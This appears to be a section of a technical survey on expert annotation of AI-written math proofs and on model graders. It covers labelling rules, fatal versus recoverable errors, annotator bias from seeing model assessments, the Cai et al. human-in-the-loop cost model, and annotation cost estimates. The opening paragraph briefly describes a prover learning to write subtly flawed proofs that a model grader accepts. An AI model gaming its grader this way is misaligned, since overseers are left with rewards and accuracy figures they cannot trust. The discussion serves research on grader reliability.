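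A proof with an inserted error looks correct almost everywhere. A prover rewarded by a model grader may learn to write similar proofs, so the grader's agreement with experts on ordinary attempts may overstate its reliability as a source of reward, especially late in training.

### Why graders disagree

Some disagreements come from labelling rules rather than mathematics. In the example of multiples of 4 and 6, steps 12 to 20 are wrong under Hard2Verify's rules, which count any step that depends on an error as an error. PRM800K's usable labels stop at step 12, so two annotators who understood the trace identically could still label the remaining eight steps differently.

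An omission is harder to label, because there may be no wrong step to mark. If a proof omits a whole case, Hard2Verify's annotators mark the conclusion as wrong. That rule is reasonable for grading, but a hint inserted at the conclusion would come after most of the argument had been written.

The first error may also not be the one that matters. Kong and colleagues distinguish *fatal* errors, which break the argument as a whole, from *recoverable* ones, which a small correction would fix. One of their proofs is meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is recoverable. Step 9 assumes that the only candidate for a minimum is the minimum, without showing that a minimum exists, which is fatal. An annotator who stopped at the first error would mark step 5, and correcting it would leave the proof invalid.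 For this reason, Kong and colleagues had experts read the whole proof and record both kinds of error. InT's instruction to look for the first *critical* error serves the same purpose, but a 4-billion-parameter model has to decide which errors are critical.

Graders also differ over how much justification a step needs. In one Hard2Verify solution, Gemini proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. The annotators rejected the step, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted it. GPT-5.5 sometimes made the opposite mistake on Kong and colleagues' proofs. It rejected 95 valid ones, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about routine steps that mathematicians usually leave out. It also accepted 112 flawed proofs, so making it stricter or more lenient would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

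Partial marks are also hard to assign, because an early error can make later work worthless. One altered proof sets up a graph incorrectly and then applies a well-known theorem to it. The human grade was 0. Gemini 3 Pro took points off for the graph but gave full marks for the later steps, and its 16 grades averaged 5.25. Gemini 3 Pro gave another proof 7 every time because it treated an algebra mistake as a typo, while the human grade was 5.

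Averaging or voting can't remove this kind of error. On 38 of the 48 proofs, Gemini's 16 attempts agreed, and its majority grade was 1.4 points too high on average. Ospanov and colleagues got better results by having the model write the strongest argument for each of the eight grades, then judge which argument the proof best supported. Gemini's agreement with the human grades rose from 0.45 to 0.63, and its grades were then 0.3 points too high on average.

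### Showing annotators a model's assessment

Expert annotators increasingly have access to model output as they work. DeepSeek's experts checked faults that its verifier had reported. Kong and colleagues' annotators saw model-written assessments, lists of errors and predictions of the first wrong step, but were told not to trust them by default. Hard2Verify's annotators could consult language models.

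Giving annotators a model's list of faults to check could bias the labels in a way that is hard to notice. Annotators will probably confirm the real faults and dismiss the false ones, but they may look less carefully for faults that aren't on the list. The labels would then omit faults the model missed, and any model trained on those labels would learn to miss them too. Measured agreement between models and experts would also be too high. On the other hand, the list can include subtle errors that a tired reader would miss, so the labels might be better overall.

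Kong and colleagues didn't test for either effect, and telling annotators to be sceptical doesn't show that they were. A simple test would randomly hide the model's assessment for half of the proofs and have a separate group of experts, who never see any assessments, establish which faults are real. If annotators missed more of the faults the model hadn't listed when they saw its assessment than when they didn't, the assessments would be causing harm. At Hard2Verify's pace of 90 minutes per first reading, 100 proofs would take the annotators being tested 150 hours, plus the second group's time.

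### What 2,000 expert annotations bought

Kong and colleagues also trained a grader on about 2,000 expert annotations, in one of the few experiments to show what expert comments add at each stage of training. They started with a 35-billion-parameter model and used GRPO. A second model set the reward by comparing each of the grader's reports with the expert's. The table shows results on 94 proofs held out of training.

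| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 63% | 80% |
| Starting model | 76% | 52% |
| Reward for the right verdict | 66% | 67% |
| Reward for the right verdict and reasons | 66% | 72% |
| With more expert annotations | 57% | 80% |
| With repaired proofs as well | 81% | 77% |
| The same, accepting a proof only if eight readings all do | 79% | 85% |

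The grader caught more flawed proofs, without rejecting more valid ones, when it was rewarded for matching the experts' reasons as well as their verdicts. Adding more annotations then made it too strict. Kong and colleagues had sent the experts proofs that were likely to contain errors, so most of the new examples were negative.

The experts' suggested corrections solved this problem. Models used them to revise the faulty proofs, and about 1,200 revised proofs that passed a check by stronger models became positive examples. The share of valid proofs that the grader accepted rose from 57% to 81%. Verdicts alone can't be used this way, although the corrections here improved a grader and not a model that solves problems.

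The test is small, and the training data may have included other proofs of the same problems. The trained grader also had reference solutions, which GPT-5.5 may not have had. So the comparison between stages is better evidence than the trained grader's lead over GPT-5.5.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

Experts waste time when they review attempts that are obviously right. In *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought*, written before reasoning models existed, Cai, Chang and Han (2023) proposed a way to choose which attempts to review. In their Manual Correction System, people corrected GPT-3's reasoning while it was answering questions. The corrections weren't used for training, but the method for choosing cases and the attempt to weigh cost against benefit also apply to training data.

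The system worked as follows:

1. GPT-3 answers a question five times, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. A program measures how much the five answers disagree.
3. For the 40% of questions with the most disagreement, a person reads the most probable piece of reasoning and changes, adds or deletes a sentence where it is wrong.
4. GPT-3 reads the corrected reasoning and gives a final answer.

The measure of disagreement is the entropy of the answers,

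$$D = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the share of attempts that gave answer $a$. Suppose five attempts at the multiples problem give 375 three times, 333 once and 416 once. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so $D$ is 0.95. If all five agree, $D$ is 0.

On SingleEq, a set of simple word problems, GPT-3's first answer was right 98% of the time when all five answers agreed and 51% of the time when they didn't, so disagreement was a good guide to which questions needed human correction. It was a much worse guide on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge, where a third of the unanimous answers were wrong. The filter ranks those questions last for correction.

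Kong and colleagues used the same idea to choose proofs for their experts, but looked for disagreement between a model's repeated verdicts rather than between answers. DeepSeek's labelling procedure could likewise send undecided proofs to experts. All three methods can miss errors that a model makes consistently, such as Gemini's generous grades for the altered proofs. Giving experts a random sample of unanimous cases as well would help find such errors.

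People took about 30 seconds to correct one sentence of the reasoning on SingleEq, compared with 60 seconds to correct all of it. On GSM8K, the times were 45 and 77 seconds. But Cai and colleagues found that a single edit could repair only 16% of the faulty reasoning on GSM8K. The rest had problems such as a misread question or a wrong approach from the start. On AddSub, an easier set, a single edit could repair 92%.

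### Weighing the cost against the benefit

Cai and colleagues calculated the average cost per question as

$$\text{cost} = (N+1)\,p_{\text{model}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{person}},$$

where $N$ is the number of initial attempts, $\alpha$ is the share of questions that go to a person, and the two prices are for one model answer and one human correction. On SingleEq, a model answer cost \$0.08 and a correction cost \$0.0625, which is 30 seconds at about the US minimum wage. With five attempts and 40% of questions corrected, the cost was

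$$6 \times 0.08 + 0.4 \times 0.0625 = \$0.505.$$

Combined with majority voting, this reached 94.1% accuracy, compared with 85.0% for one unaided answer. A person working alone reached 93.2% for \$0.125, so at these prices it was simplest to leave out the model. Computation made up 95% of the system's cost. For expert corrections today, the proportions would be reversed, because a model's answer can cost cents while an expert may take an hour to correct an olympiad proof.

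To decide how to divide a budget, they borrowed a standard formula from economics. If $x_h$ is the amount of human work and $x_m$ the amount of model work, the benefit is

$$u = x_h^{\,c}\,x_m^{\,d}.$$

With a budget $B$ and prices $p_h$ and $p_m$, the greatest benefit comes from

$$x_h = \frac{c}{c+d}\cdot\frac{B}{p_h}, \qquad x_m = \frac{d}{c+d}\cdot\frac{B}{p_m}.$$

Cai and colleagues estimated $c = 1.94$ and $d = 2.05$ from users' satisfaction ratings. For a budget of \$100, the formula assigns \$48.60 to people and \$51.40 to the model. At the prices above, that buys about 778 corrections and 642 model answers.

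The paper's own system can't use that mixture. It needs six model answers per question, and people correct two questions in five, so each correction comes with 15 model answers. The formula also always gives people 48.6% of the budget, regardless of their price. It assigns no benefit to a model working alone, although GPT-3 alone answered 85% of the questions correctly. The cost equation is still useful, but a realistic estimate of the benefit would require measuring how much accuracy improves with each additional correction.

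### An estimate for 1,000 attempts

The table uses the Hard2Verify times to estimate roughly what different kinds of expert input would cost for 1,000 written solutions to olympiad-level problems. It assumes pay of \$100 per hour, which is a round number chosen for easy scaling and not a market rate. Only the times for labelling steps are measured. The other times are assumptions: 75 minutes for an expert to find the first serious error and write a hint, and three hours to write a reference solution.

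| Expert input | Time for each | Total hours | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step labelled and reviewed | 153 minutes | 2,550 | \$255,000 |
| Every step labelled, without review | 90 minutes | 1,500 | \$150,000 |
| One hint per attempt, without review | 75 minutes | 1,250 | \$125,000 |
| Reference solutions for 125 problems, with eight attempts at each | 3 hours | 375 | \$37,500 |
| Reference solutions for 1,000 problems, with one attempt at each | 3 hours | 3,000 | \$300,000 |

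Writing a hint takes nearly as long as producing a full set of unreviewed labels, because annotators spend most of their time understanding the attempt. The annotators who placed hints in 30 traces for CoRT presumably worked much faster, since they only had to recognise two habits.

A reference solution can be reused across attempts, so on these assumptions writing one costs less than writing hints once there are at least three attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning makes many more attempts than that, and competition problems often already have solutions, so the additional cost for them may be close to zero. This explains much of the appeal of InT and SPLICE.

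The estimate is for finished solutions of about nine steps, but a raw reasoning trace can have more than 100, including abandoned ideas. At 16 minutes per step, a 100-step trace would take about 27 hours to annotate, and 1,000 such traces would cost \$2.7 million. These figures are probably too high, because steps in a raw trace are shorter and many need only a glance, but they suggest why annotators usually judge finished solutions.

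Annotation times could also be very different outside mathematics. A doctor or lawyer correcting a model's reasoning would often have no official solution to consult. Two of them might reasonably disagree about the conclusion as well as the steps, so more of the budget would have to go to second opinions.
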